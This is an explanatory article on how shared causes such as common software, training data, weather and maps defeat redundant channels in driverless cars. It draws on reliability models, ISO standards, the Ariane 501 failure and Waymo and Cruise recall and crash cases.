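# Common-cause failures that defeat redundancy in automated driving systems

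## How redundancy in a driverless car works and what common-cause failure means

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle. Builders of driverless cars duplicate many of the important parts so that the car keeps working when one breaks. This is called redundancy, and it can mean having more than one component, or more than one complete control path, for the same function. Redundancy protects well against the breakdown of a single part, but much less well against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables the original and its duplicate together.

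Common-cause failures predate driverless cars. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, gives the example of a mechanic who adjusts a truck's brakes using the procedure for an older model, which lacks a step that the newer brakes need. The truck has several redundant brakes, but all of them can fail because the mechanic left out the same step on each one.

A car's need for redundancy depends on who takes over when the automation fails. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a driver watches the road throughout and is the fallback. At Level 3, the system drives by itself, but a person must stay ready to take over. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the system provides its own fallback within its operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which the system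 is approved. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) conclude in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a Level 4 car's sensors, computers, communication links, power supply, brakes and steering must therefore be good enough both for normal driving and for detecting a fault and stopping after it.

### From the sensors to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a robotaxi, the car's cameras, lidar and radar all register the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how each type of sensor works and where it is weak. Cameras capture the most detail, but glare, darkness and bad weather degrade their images, and distance has to be calculated indirectly. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture by sending out laser pulses and measuring the light that returns, but fog and rain scatter the pulses.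 Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. It works well in darkness and bad weather, but reflections can produce "ghost" objects that are not there.

Perception software turns these streams of data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and localization software works out where the car is. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several US cities, maps each new area in advance, down to the kerbs and crosswalks. Its cars match live sensor data against that map because satellite positioning can weaken or drop out. Together, perception and localization produce the world model, which is the system's current estimate of the road, the objects on it and the car's position. Prediction software then estimates where the pedestrian will go next, planning software selects a path and a speed, and the computer sends commands to the brakes and steering.

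Nearly every step of this chain has a backup. According to Waymo, its cars have a second computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. Separate collision-avoidance systems monitor the road ahead and behind, and can brake if the main system does not respond. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and the car has a complete second braking system. Independent power sources provide backup if a circuit fails. Two inertial units track the car's motion along the road and check each other, and either can take over from the other.

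Each of these guards against a specific breakdown, such as a dead processor or a failed steering motor, and duplication works as intended against such breakdowns. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review that cites the duplicate brakes and steering of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, rates redundancy as the most robust response to a component outage, but also as expensive and heavy.

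Parts described as "independent" may still be vulnerable to the same fault. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) likens the company's newer computer to "two independent engines", which normally share the work and can each take over if the other develops a fault. The computer connects directly to the vehicle's liquid cooling system, but Waymo does not say whether each half has its own cooling circuit. If the halves share one, a coolant leak could affect both, even though either could still take over if a chip in the other burnt out.

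Not every function in a driverless car has a true duplicate. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that redundancy in these cars is often selective and incomplete, and that different sensors preserve different parts of the information. A camera can read the colour of a traffic light but a radar cannot, so a car that loses all its cameras loses information that its remaining sensors cannot supply, however many it has.

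It therefore helps to count complete paths as well as parts. A channel is one complete path from sensing to a driving command that can drive the car or bring it to a safe stop without the other channels. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a channel as including the sensors and all the processing up to the motion plan, while the channels share the steering and the drive. It describes a commercial design from the supplier Mobileye in which one channel uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar, each with its own world model.

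The example from here on is a simple imaginary robotaxi with two channels, A and B. Each channel has its own cameras, lidar, radar, computer and power feed. A drives the car while B runs alongside, and if A fails, B takes control to stop the car safely. Both channels send commands to the same brakes and steering, which have backup motors and circuits.

### Why the car must keep working after a failure

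When a driver-assistance feature develops a fault, it can switch itself off because a human is driving. In a driverless car, some part of the system has to keep sensing, steering and braking until the car has stopped. If the car's only computer shuts down at 100 km/h, the car is covering about 28 metres every second with nothing steering it.

Regulators call this last piece of driving a minimal risk manoeuvre. Its goal is the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue the trip. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The terms are still changing, and one draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

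How much equipment must survive a failure depends on what the car must still do. Ferreira and Fallahi treat this as a separate design choice, since a car that must keep driving at reduced performance may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. The equipment needed for stopping also varies. Braking in the current lane takes little more than brakes and rough detection of what lies ahead, while reaching the shoulder across two lanes of traffic also takes steering, a reliable position estimate and a view to the side and rear. If B can only brake in its lane, it protects the passengers less than they might expect from a "backup channel".

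A stopped car is not necessarily safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, and that a car at rest in a fast lane just beyond a bend is still in danger. Under the EU rules they discuss, the car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

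The two also compiled a list of nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, including hardware faults, software errors, loss of internal power, loss of the radio connection, fog banks, heavy rain and wrong road markings. Many of these affect more than one part of the car. Fog, for example, surrounds every sensor. The car needs a working channel to carry out the stop, so it cannot do so if whatever disabled A has also disabled B.

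### Faults, insufficiencies and two standards

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint or a programming mistake. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system, and the error can cause a failure, which means a part no longer does what it should.

A duplicate helps when hardware wears out or breaks at random, because the chips in A and B are unlikely to fail in the same minute. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but engineers can predict the failure rate for a large number of chips with reasonable accuracy, according to the glossary in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*. A systematic fault is a fault in design, code, data or specification, and it is present in every copy. If A and B run the same program and receive the same input, the same mistake can stop both at once.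 Replacing the part with an identical one does not fix a systematic fault, which requires a change to the design or the way the part is made.

A car can also go wrong without a fault if it has a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as built but cannot handle a particular situation. In one such case, from a road-test video that Fu and colleagues analysed, the perception software detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but the prediction software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross, and the human driver had to take over.

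Such cases are not rare. Fu and colleagues studied more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions when test cars dropped out of automated driving, in reports that companies filed in California for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is rough because the companies described causes in very different detail, and disengagements usually don't come close to a crash. The ratio may also partly reflect the success of redundancy and other established protections, which already deal with many faults before anyone has to intervene. Still, it is a reason not to judge a car's safety by its backup components alone.

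Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization cover different parts of this subject. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers functional safety, meaning protection from hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It sets requirements for manufacturers to avoid or control random hardware failures and systematic failures, from development through decommissioning.

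ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when the electronics work as built but the function itself is inadequate. Examples include a sensor with too little range and a machine-learned detector that misses an unusual object. The standard also covers maps and remote operators when they can affect safety, but it excludes cyberattacks.

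A common cause can fall under either standard, depending on the type of cause rather than its effect. Suppose both channels fail to register an overturned lorry. If a programming mistake in their common code deletes the detection, that is a systematic fault, covered by ISO 26262. If the code is correct but the training data for both detectors contained no overturned lorries, that is a functional insufficiency, covered by ISO 21448. ISO notes in the newer standard that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. Some cases involve both. A slightly misaligned radar may do no harm on a clear day but a good deal in fog, when the cameras are of little use.

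Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers the formal analysis of dependent failures, a procedure for finding causes that could defeat supposedly separate components, but ISO (2018) excludes the nominal performance of the electronics from Part 9. The nearest counterpart in ISO 21448 is the "multiple-point functional insufficiency", in which the limits of several elements cause harm only in combination. Its definition allows a single triggering condition, such as fog, to activate them all. ISO has marked both Part 9 and ISO 21448 for revision.

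### One cause, two channels

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause, such as a bug in their common software that stops them all at the same moment. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, as when a short circuit in one channel's computer causes a surge that destroys another's. Engineers call both dependent failures, meaning that the probability of the failures occurring together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. The categories can overlap, because under ISO's 2018 vocabulary a cascading failure may be the root cause of a common-cause failure.

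Two channels are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. ISO 26262 uses the word more narrowly. According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, two elements count as independent if no dependent failure between them leads to the violation of a safety goal. A and B could both lose their passenger displays to one bug and still count as independent, because losing the displays would not violate a safety goal.

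A common cause can also defeat the checks that should reveal it. In ISO's example, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one cause makes both readings wrong by similar amounts, the difference stays small and the system carries on. ISO calls this a common-mode failure, meaning that several elements fail in the same manner. Similarly, comparing channels A and B can reveal an error in one of them, but not when both miss the lorry, because their outputs then agree.

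The table lists what A and B may share and the protection that two copies still give in each case. The last column follows ISO's allocation of causes as closely as these examples allow.

| What A and B share | One cause that can defeat both | What two copies still protect against | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug that the same input triggers in both programs | A crash from a memory fault in one computer | ISO 26262 |
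| Training data | No examples of an unusual object | A damaged model file on one computer | ISO 21448 |
| Chips | A design flaw in the processor type | Wear or a bad joint in one chip | ISO 26262 |
| Power | A fault upstream of both feeds | A blown fuse or broken wire in one feed | ISO 26262 |
| Weather | Dense fog around the whole car | Dirt or damage on one sensor | ISO 21448, partly ISO 26262 |
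| Map | A new road layout missing from the map | A corrupt map file on one computer | ISO 21448 |
| Network | A regional mobile outage | The failure of one modem | Both |
| Human supervisors | More calls for help than the staff can answer | The absence of one operator | ISO 21448 |

Several rows describe causes that can affect more than one car. Cars in one fleet commonly run the same software release, use the same map and rely on the same remote staff, so a cause that defeats both channels in one car can defeat them in many others on the same day.

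## How much redundancy is worth when failures are correlated

The value of the second channel in the imaginary robotaxi depends on how often A and B fail on the same case. A case can be any unit of driving, such as a trip, a kilometre or a camera frame, as long as the calculation uses the same unit throughout. Let p be the probability that a channel fails on a given case, and suppose for now that p is the same for both channels and that the car is in danger only when both fail.

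If the channels are independent, their failure probabilities multiply:

P(both fail) = p × p = p²

If each of two channels fails on 1 case in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 case in 100 million. By this calculation, the second channel makes the car 10,000 times safer.

To allow for dependence, give each channel an indicator that equals 1 when the channel fails and 0 when it works. Each indicator has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two indicators is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds the product, P(both fail) − p². The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for equal channels is p(1 − p):

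ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives the joint probability:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The last step drops the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 when failures are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the same approximation.

Now suppose that ρ = 0.01. The term ρp is 1 in a million and p² is still 1 in 100 million, so both channels fail on about 1.01 cases in a million. That is about a hundred times the rate for independent channels. Gottschalk and colleagues consider correlations this low rare in nature.

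If A and B each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that B fails when A has failed is about ρ + p. With p = 0.0001, that is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but about 1 in 100 if ρ = 0.01. The car needs B only when A has failed, so B's record in all other cases is weak evidence of its worth as a backup.

Correlation is harmless only when ρ is well below p, so it matters more as the channels get better. Making both channels ten times more reliable makes the pair a hundred times more reliable if their failures are independent, but only about ten times more reliable if ρ = 0.01. Negative correlation, where the channels tend to fail on different cases, helps little. At best the two channels never fail together, which lowers the pair's failure probability from 1 in 100 million to zero. Positive correlation can raise it by almost 1 in 10,000,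 which would cancel the whole benefit of having B.

A backup is often weaker than the main channel. For channels with different failure probabilities, the general formula replaces p² with the product of the two probabilities, and p(1 − p) with the product of the two standard deviations. If the main channel fails on 1 case in 10,000 and the backup on 1 in 100, they would fail together on 1 case in a million if their failures were independent, but on about 11 in a million with a correlation of ρ = 0.01.

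### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers had a simpler way to describe the same problem long before anyone built a robotaxi. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits a channel's failure rate λ into two parts. The part βλ comes from shared causes that also disable the channel's twin, and the remaining (1 − β)λ comes from causes that affect one channel alone. For a single case, this gives:

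P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 1% and p = 1 in 10,000, shared causes contribute 1 joint failure per million cases and coincidence adds about 1 per 100 million, so the total is again about 1.01 per million.

For rare failures, β and ρ are therefore nearly equal, but using β means assuming a shared cause that always takes down both channels, whereas ρ measures only how often the failures coincide, whatever the reason.

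*Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) reproduces one of Fleming's examples, in which either of two diesel generators is enough. Each fails about once in 1,000 hours, and β, estimated from experience at US nuclear plants, is 0.133. Over a 100-hour mission without repairs, the probability of losing both is about 2%, against 0.9% if their failures were independent. This large β only doubles the risk because each generator already has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of failing during the mission, whereas the much smaller β in the robotaxi example increases the risk a hundredfold.

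### Three channels and majority voting

Suppose the robotaxi gets a third channel, C, and any one channel is enough. If all three fail independently, the car loses all of them in 1 case in a trillion.

Designers may prefer a majority vote, in which two of the three channels have to agree. One reason is that when two channels disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Another is that, as Gottschalk and colleagues note, a group of detectors that reports a pedestrian whenever any one member does will produce more false detections as the group grows. But with voting, any two failures defeat the system. Three pairs are possible, so a system with independent channels fails in about 3p² of cases, or 3 in 100 million.

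The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. The common-cause term is then βp regardless of how many channels there are or how they vote, so C adds almost nothing. This can be too pessimistic, because in practice a shared cause often disables only some of the channels. PDS, a Norwegian method for industrial safety systems, corrects for this by assuming, based on expert judgement, that when two channels have failed together, the third also fails half the time. Rausand and Lundteigen give the resulting multipliers for βp as 0.5 when one of three channels is enough and 2 when two of three must work.

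The table applies both versions to the robotaxi, with p = 1 in 10,000 and β = 1%. All figures are system failures per million cases.

| Arrangement | Independent channels | Shared cause disables every channel | With the PDS correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, one must work | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Three channels, one must work | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three channels, two must work | 0.03 | 1.03 | 2.03 |

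If channel failures were independent, adding a third channel would reduce the probability of system failure 10,000-fold. After correcting for shared causes, the third channel only halves that probability if any one working channel is enough. If two channels must agree, the three-channel car fails about twice as often as the two-channel car, because there are more pairs of channels that a shared cause can disable. Voting may still be the right choice, since these figures leave out the harm done by false alarms.

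Another model treats shared causes as random shocks, each of which may disable some channels but not others. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, technicians test three channels once a year. Each channel fails on its own 5 times per million hours. Shocks arrive 10 times per million hours, and each shock has a 20% chance of disabling any given channel. Fewer than 1 shock in 100 disables all three. Even so, shocks account for about 94% of the probability that all three are down when they are needed, and for about 70% of the probability that at least two are down.

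In *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024) simulated the lifetimes of three-component systems under three kinds of dependence. In the simplest, each component's lifetime was a blend of its own random draw and one shared by all three. In the second, all three components had some probability of failing at the same moment. In the third, each component separately had some probability of joining a common failure. The researchers ran about 10 million simulated lifetimes for each setting, from complete independence to complete dependence.

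Dependence between failures shortened the life of systems that needed only one working component, as expected. It lengthened the life of systems that needed all three, because when any single failure stops the system, failures that occur together do less damage than failures spread over time. Channel A is a system of this second kind if it needs its camera, computer and power feed all to work. Shared causes within A therefore don't in themselves threaten redundancy, but causes that affect both A and B do.

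Two-out-of-three voting gave mixed results. For the lifetimes that Julitz and colleagues used, which have a constant failure rate, going from complete independence to complete dependence raises the mean lifetime by a fifth and leaves the median where it was, while the most likely time of failure moves earlier. (Their conclusion reverses the results for the mean and the most likely time, but their results for the blended model agree with the arithmetic.)

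The longer mean lifetime of fully dependent voting channels is of little use to a passenger. They become more reliable than independent channels only once a single channel has a 50% chance of having failed, and a maintained car should never get near that point. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, voting fails in 3 cases in 100 million when the channels are independent and in 1 in 10,000 when they always fail together.

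### How much testing redundancy can save

Redundancy could also make testing cheaper. If two moderately reliable perception subsystems together form one extremely reliable system, a company only has to prove that each subsystem is moderately reliable. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much less test data this would require, and how much of that reduction would remain if the subsystems' failures were correlated.

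The calculation starts from German traffic in 2019, when there were 4 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. In the best case, the one that needs the least data, an automated car has to be ten times safer than that, and perception errors are allowed half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate, p_tol, is then one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.

Suppose a test fleet drives N kilometres without a fatal accident. If the true rate were exactly p_tol, the probability of this would be (1 − p_tol)^N. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, this probability must be at most 5%, so N must be at least about 3/p_tol. That comes to 15 billion kilometres, or 1.5 trillion images at one labelled frame every 10 metres.

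If two subsystems fail independently, each needs a failure rate no higher than the square root of p_tol, about one failure in 70,000 kilometres. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the ρp term dominates and each subsystem can fail at most once in 50 million kilometres. The table gives the resulting totals. Its last two rows include a separate test set for each subsystem and a slightly stricter confidence level. The costs assume five minutes of labelling per frame at close to Germany's 2019 minimum wage.

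| What the company tests | Failure-free distance | Labelled frames in total | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system directly | 15 billion km | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 260,000 km each | 52 million | about €40 million |
| Two subsystems with ρ = 0.01 | 184 million km each | 37 billion | about €29 billion |

The direct test would cost a third of Germany's gross domestic product for that year. Cheaper labelling would reduce this cost, but not the number of frames needed. A correlation of 0.01 between two subsystems multiplies the data needed to test them by about 700. Correlation also reduces the benefit of adding a third subsystem. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing three independent subsystems would take about 1.5 million frames, or about 2 million at the stricter confidence level. Similarly weak correlations among the three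 raise the total to at least 1.5 billion.

The absolute totals depend heavily on assumptions. In the researchers' worst case, the direct test needs 23,000 trillion frames, some 15,000 times as many as in the best case. Three assumptions account for a factor of ten each: the distance an average human drives per fatal accident caused, the distance between frames that count as separate evidence, and how much safer than humans the car has to be. Perception's share of the permitted risk contributes a factor of five, and the confidence level a factor of three. The researchers describe most of these choices as ad hoc. They also did not reduce the total to account for uneventful frames, because some fatal crashes with driver-assistance systems began in scenes that looked harmless to people. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed about a hundredfold, but the result would then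 apply to injuries, not deaths.

The effect of correlation varies much less. At ρ = 0.01, two subsystems need 40 to 50 times less data than the direct test in both the best and the worst case. The figure for independent subsystems is less robust because it depends on the unit of driving. The calculation uses failures per kilometre and treats two failures in the same kilometre as a joint failure, even if they are several hundred metres apart. Counting failures per frame instead would reduce the 52 million frames to about 5 million. A better unit would reflect how long a typical perception failure lasts.

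A company that wants the full saving also has to prove that the correlation is low enough. It would have to show that ρ is no larger than each subsystem's own failure probability, which is the square root of p_tol, or about 1.4 in 100,000. An estimate of a correlation from N paired observations has a standard error of about 1/√N when the true value is zero. If z is the number of standard errors that the chosen confidence level demands, the condition is:

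z/√N ≤ √p_tol, and therefore N ≥ z²/p_tol

For the confidence levels that Gottschalk and colleagues considered, z² lies between about 3 and 14. Testing the whole system directly requires N ≥ 3/p_tol in the best case, so proving independence takes about as much data as the direct test.

The standard-error formula is crude for such rare events, but simple counting gives the same distance, even for the weaker claim that ρ is about 0.01. To show with 95% confidence that A shares no more than 1 in 100 of its failures with B, testers need to see about 300 failures of A, none of them shared with B. At one failure per 50 million kilometres, that takes 15 billion kilometres. Testers can collect failures faster by seeking out difficult scenes, but a correlation measured there may not hold on ordinary roads.

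There is also little reason to expect a correlation as low as 0.01 by default. In the same researchers' small image-recognition experiments, even the most diverse networks had error correlations close to 0.6. At that level, B would prevent fewer than half of the failures that A alone would have.

### Why hardware beta factors do not apply to learned software

Engineers who lack failure data usually estimate β from a checklist. The best-known checklist is in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers answer 37 questions about a design and add up the points. In a draft of the method, IEC (1997) asked, for example, whether the channels are on separate circuit boards, whether their signal cables run separately and whether different people maintain them at different times. Engineers then convert the score to a β between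 0.5% and 5% for the computers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators.

These percentages are uncertain even for the equipment they describe. IEC acknowledged in the draft that it knew of no data for calibrating the method and had relied on engineering judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) later reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It estimated β at 11% to 20% for seven groups of equipment, including valves, gas detectors and pressure transmitters. An industry handbook from 2013 had given 5% to 7%, and the IEC range for sensors and actuators stops at 10%.

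Govardhan Rao disagrees, arguing that the IEC checklist often gives conservative estimates and so leads to unnecessary safety features. The oil and gas data suggest otherwise, but not conclusively. Hauge and colleagues counted simultaneous failures of similar components anywhere on an installation, including valves that were not duplicates of each other, and their results varied widely between sites.

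The checklist method that gives the 1% does not apply to the perception errors of A and B, because those errors come from learned software. IEC limited the method to hardware and warned against using it for a failure rate that includes software. The published edition, IEC (2010), also describes the method as covering hardware-related common-cause failures, and a summary of the draft revision, IEC (2025), gives the same scope.

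The beta-factor method estimates the rate of common-cause failures as a fraction, β, of the random hardware failure rate. A learned detector does not wear out, and how often it misses overturned lorries depends on how often it encounters them. If A and B run identical copies of the detector on the same input, β for such errors is close to 1. Separate circuit boards and cables do not lower it, although they earn points on the checklist.

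The checklist also gives credit for time between failures. In an example from the IEC draft, a cooling fan fails and the channels that share it overheat at different rates. The second channel may fail several tens of minutes after the first, and a self-test can shut the equipment down safely in between. A robotaxi with a coolant leak might likewise have time to pull over. When both detectors miss the lorry in the same frame, there is no such interval, and a hardware self-test finds no fault because both computers are working as built.

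An engineer could still use a hardware β, preferably one from field data, for the processors and power feeds of A and B, but would need to estimate the correlation between A's and B's perception errors separately. Govardhan Rao notes that the IEC method has not kept up with technologies such as AI and has proposed 33 additional questions to update it. These may uncover more shared causes, but a checklist score cannot replace measuring how often two particular networks fail on the same scenes.

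## The same software on both computers and in every car

A program that receives the same input in the same starting state produces the same output on any working computer. If channels A and B run the same program and a bug in it turns a certain input into a wrong steering command, B's separate processor, wiring and power feed won't stop B from issuing the same wrong command as A.

Real channels never receive exactly the same input. B's cameras sit a little way from A's, and its computer may process a frame a few milliseconds later. If a bug occurs only under an exact coincidence, such as two messages arriving in a particular order, these differences may let B keep running when A stops. They don't help when a broad condition triggers the bug, such as a speed above some limit or water across the whole road, because both sets of sensors detect it.

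### How Ariane 501 lost both guidance units

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the official inquiry. Searchers recovered both failed guidance units from around the launch site, and investigators read out their memories.

The units were inertial reference systems. Each contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it pointed). The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would immediately switch to the standby, provided the standby was working. A and B have the same arrangement.

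The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. It included an alignment function, which finds north and the vertical while the rocket stands on the pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team resume after a late halt in the countdown without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its launch sequence was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.

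The alignment function converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a floating-point number, which can be very large, to an integer with a fixed limit. Engineers had found seven variables for which a conversion like this could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that the three would stay within their limits. The horizontal value did stay within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit.

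At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded the limit in the standby unit, and its computer shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

If the active unit had failed first, the standby would have kept the rocket under control for only another twentieth of a second. The IEC checklist gives credit for time between the failures of two channels, but there is almost none when both run the same program and measure the same motion.

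Both computers detected the error and shut down because their specification required it. After any exception, a program's signal that an operation has failed, a unit had to report the failure, store the details and stop its processor. That is a reasonable response to a broken chip, since the other computer can take over. Lions traces the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures, and points out that it shut down two healthy units. The alignment function had no purpose after lift-off, so the failed conversion need not have mattered.

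The inquiry recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and that designers should consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs. In the robotaxi, a bug in a minor function would then no longer stop A and B together. But data from a faulty program can also do harm. Ariane's main computer steered the rocket off course by acting on numbers that were not measurements. Designers therefore have to decide for each function whether a doubtful output is better than none.

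Tests could have revealed the problem before the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so nobody tested the units against it. Simulations of the complete flight replaced the units with software substitutes. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way. No number of Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the bug, because that rocket never gained horizontal velocity fast enough to trigger it.

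### One mistake in thousands of cars

When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a bug can affect any car that meets the conditions that trigger it. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have it. The estimate is usually 100% for driving software, but it can be low for a badly made part because only some copies are defective.

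Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) says this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and reports no injuries.

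A second set of cameras and lidars would probably have made no difference, because the car had already detected the water. A sensor that measured depth might have helped, but Waymo described the defect as a failure to stop after detecting a possibly impassable flood. If computers A and B both apply the rule "slow down and continue", their outputs will match even as the car drives into the water. The recall also covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so newer equipment had not removed the mistake.

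The 100% figure is the share of cars that had the defective version, not the share that would have driven into that flood. Only its location separated the car in San Antonio from the others. This resembles a beta factor close to 1, except that the units that share the defect are separate cars rather than redundant computers in one car.

Two Waymo cars met the same trigger within minutes of each other in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane on the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), one of the company's cars came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. The software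 could mispredict the path of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles.

Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", which may well be true. But if the two cars' failures had been independent, a second collision within minutes would have been extremely unlikely. Once the first car had misjudged the pickup, another car with the same software was likely to misjudge it too. It is hard to tell how likely from one case, because other Waymo cars may have passed the tow truck safely and Waymo did not report how many did.

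Different programs can have trouble with similar objects. In April 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 300 vehicles because its software could mispredict the movement of articulated buses and lorries, according to the recall notice *Ads software error may cause crash*.

A larger cluster occurred in freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 entries into such zones, 12 of them on just two days. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

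Waymo said these entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard. A better detector in B might catch a construction zone that A missed, but it would not help if both channels detected the cones and ranked them below another danger.

In all three recalls, the form had a field for the underlying cause, but Waymo did not state one there. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the fault came from a programming error, a gap in training data or a deliberate but poor rule, or which of the two ISO standards should have caught it. Whatever the cause, a second channel with the same code and the same trained models would fail in the same way.

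### A fallback that trusted the wrong world model

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a shared error can also make the fallback fail. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it.

Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted reconstruction of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timings with those from a separate legal investigation and classes the problem as one of functional insufficiencies. The table compares the events with what the car's software recorded.

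| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened | What the car's software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | A pedestrian and a car, neither expected to enter the robotaxi's path |
| −0.8 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Intermittent tracking of the pedestrian |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | A side impact |
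| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her | No person in front of or under the car |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins as her body resists the movement | A loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The robotaxi is still moving | One rear wheel out of step with the others |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | A stop caused by degraded equipment |

The collision software's decisive error was to place the pedestrian beside the car. It used the object tracks from just before the impact to decide which side of the car had been hit. By then the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars that supplied those tracks, and only one raised leg was in view. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

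The car was already in that lane but did not detect this because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, which Exponent lists as a contributing factor. Koopman thinks map errors are inevitable and any such system has to withstand them. He also argues that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath it.

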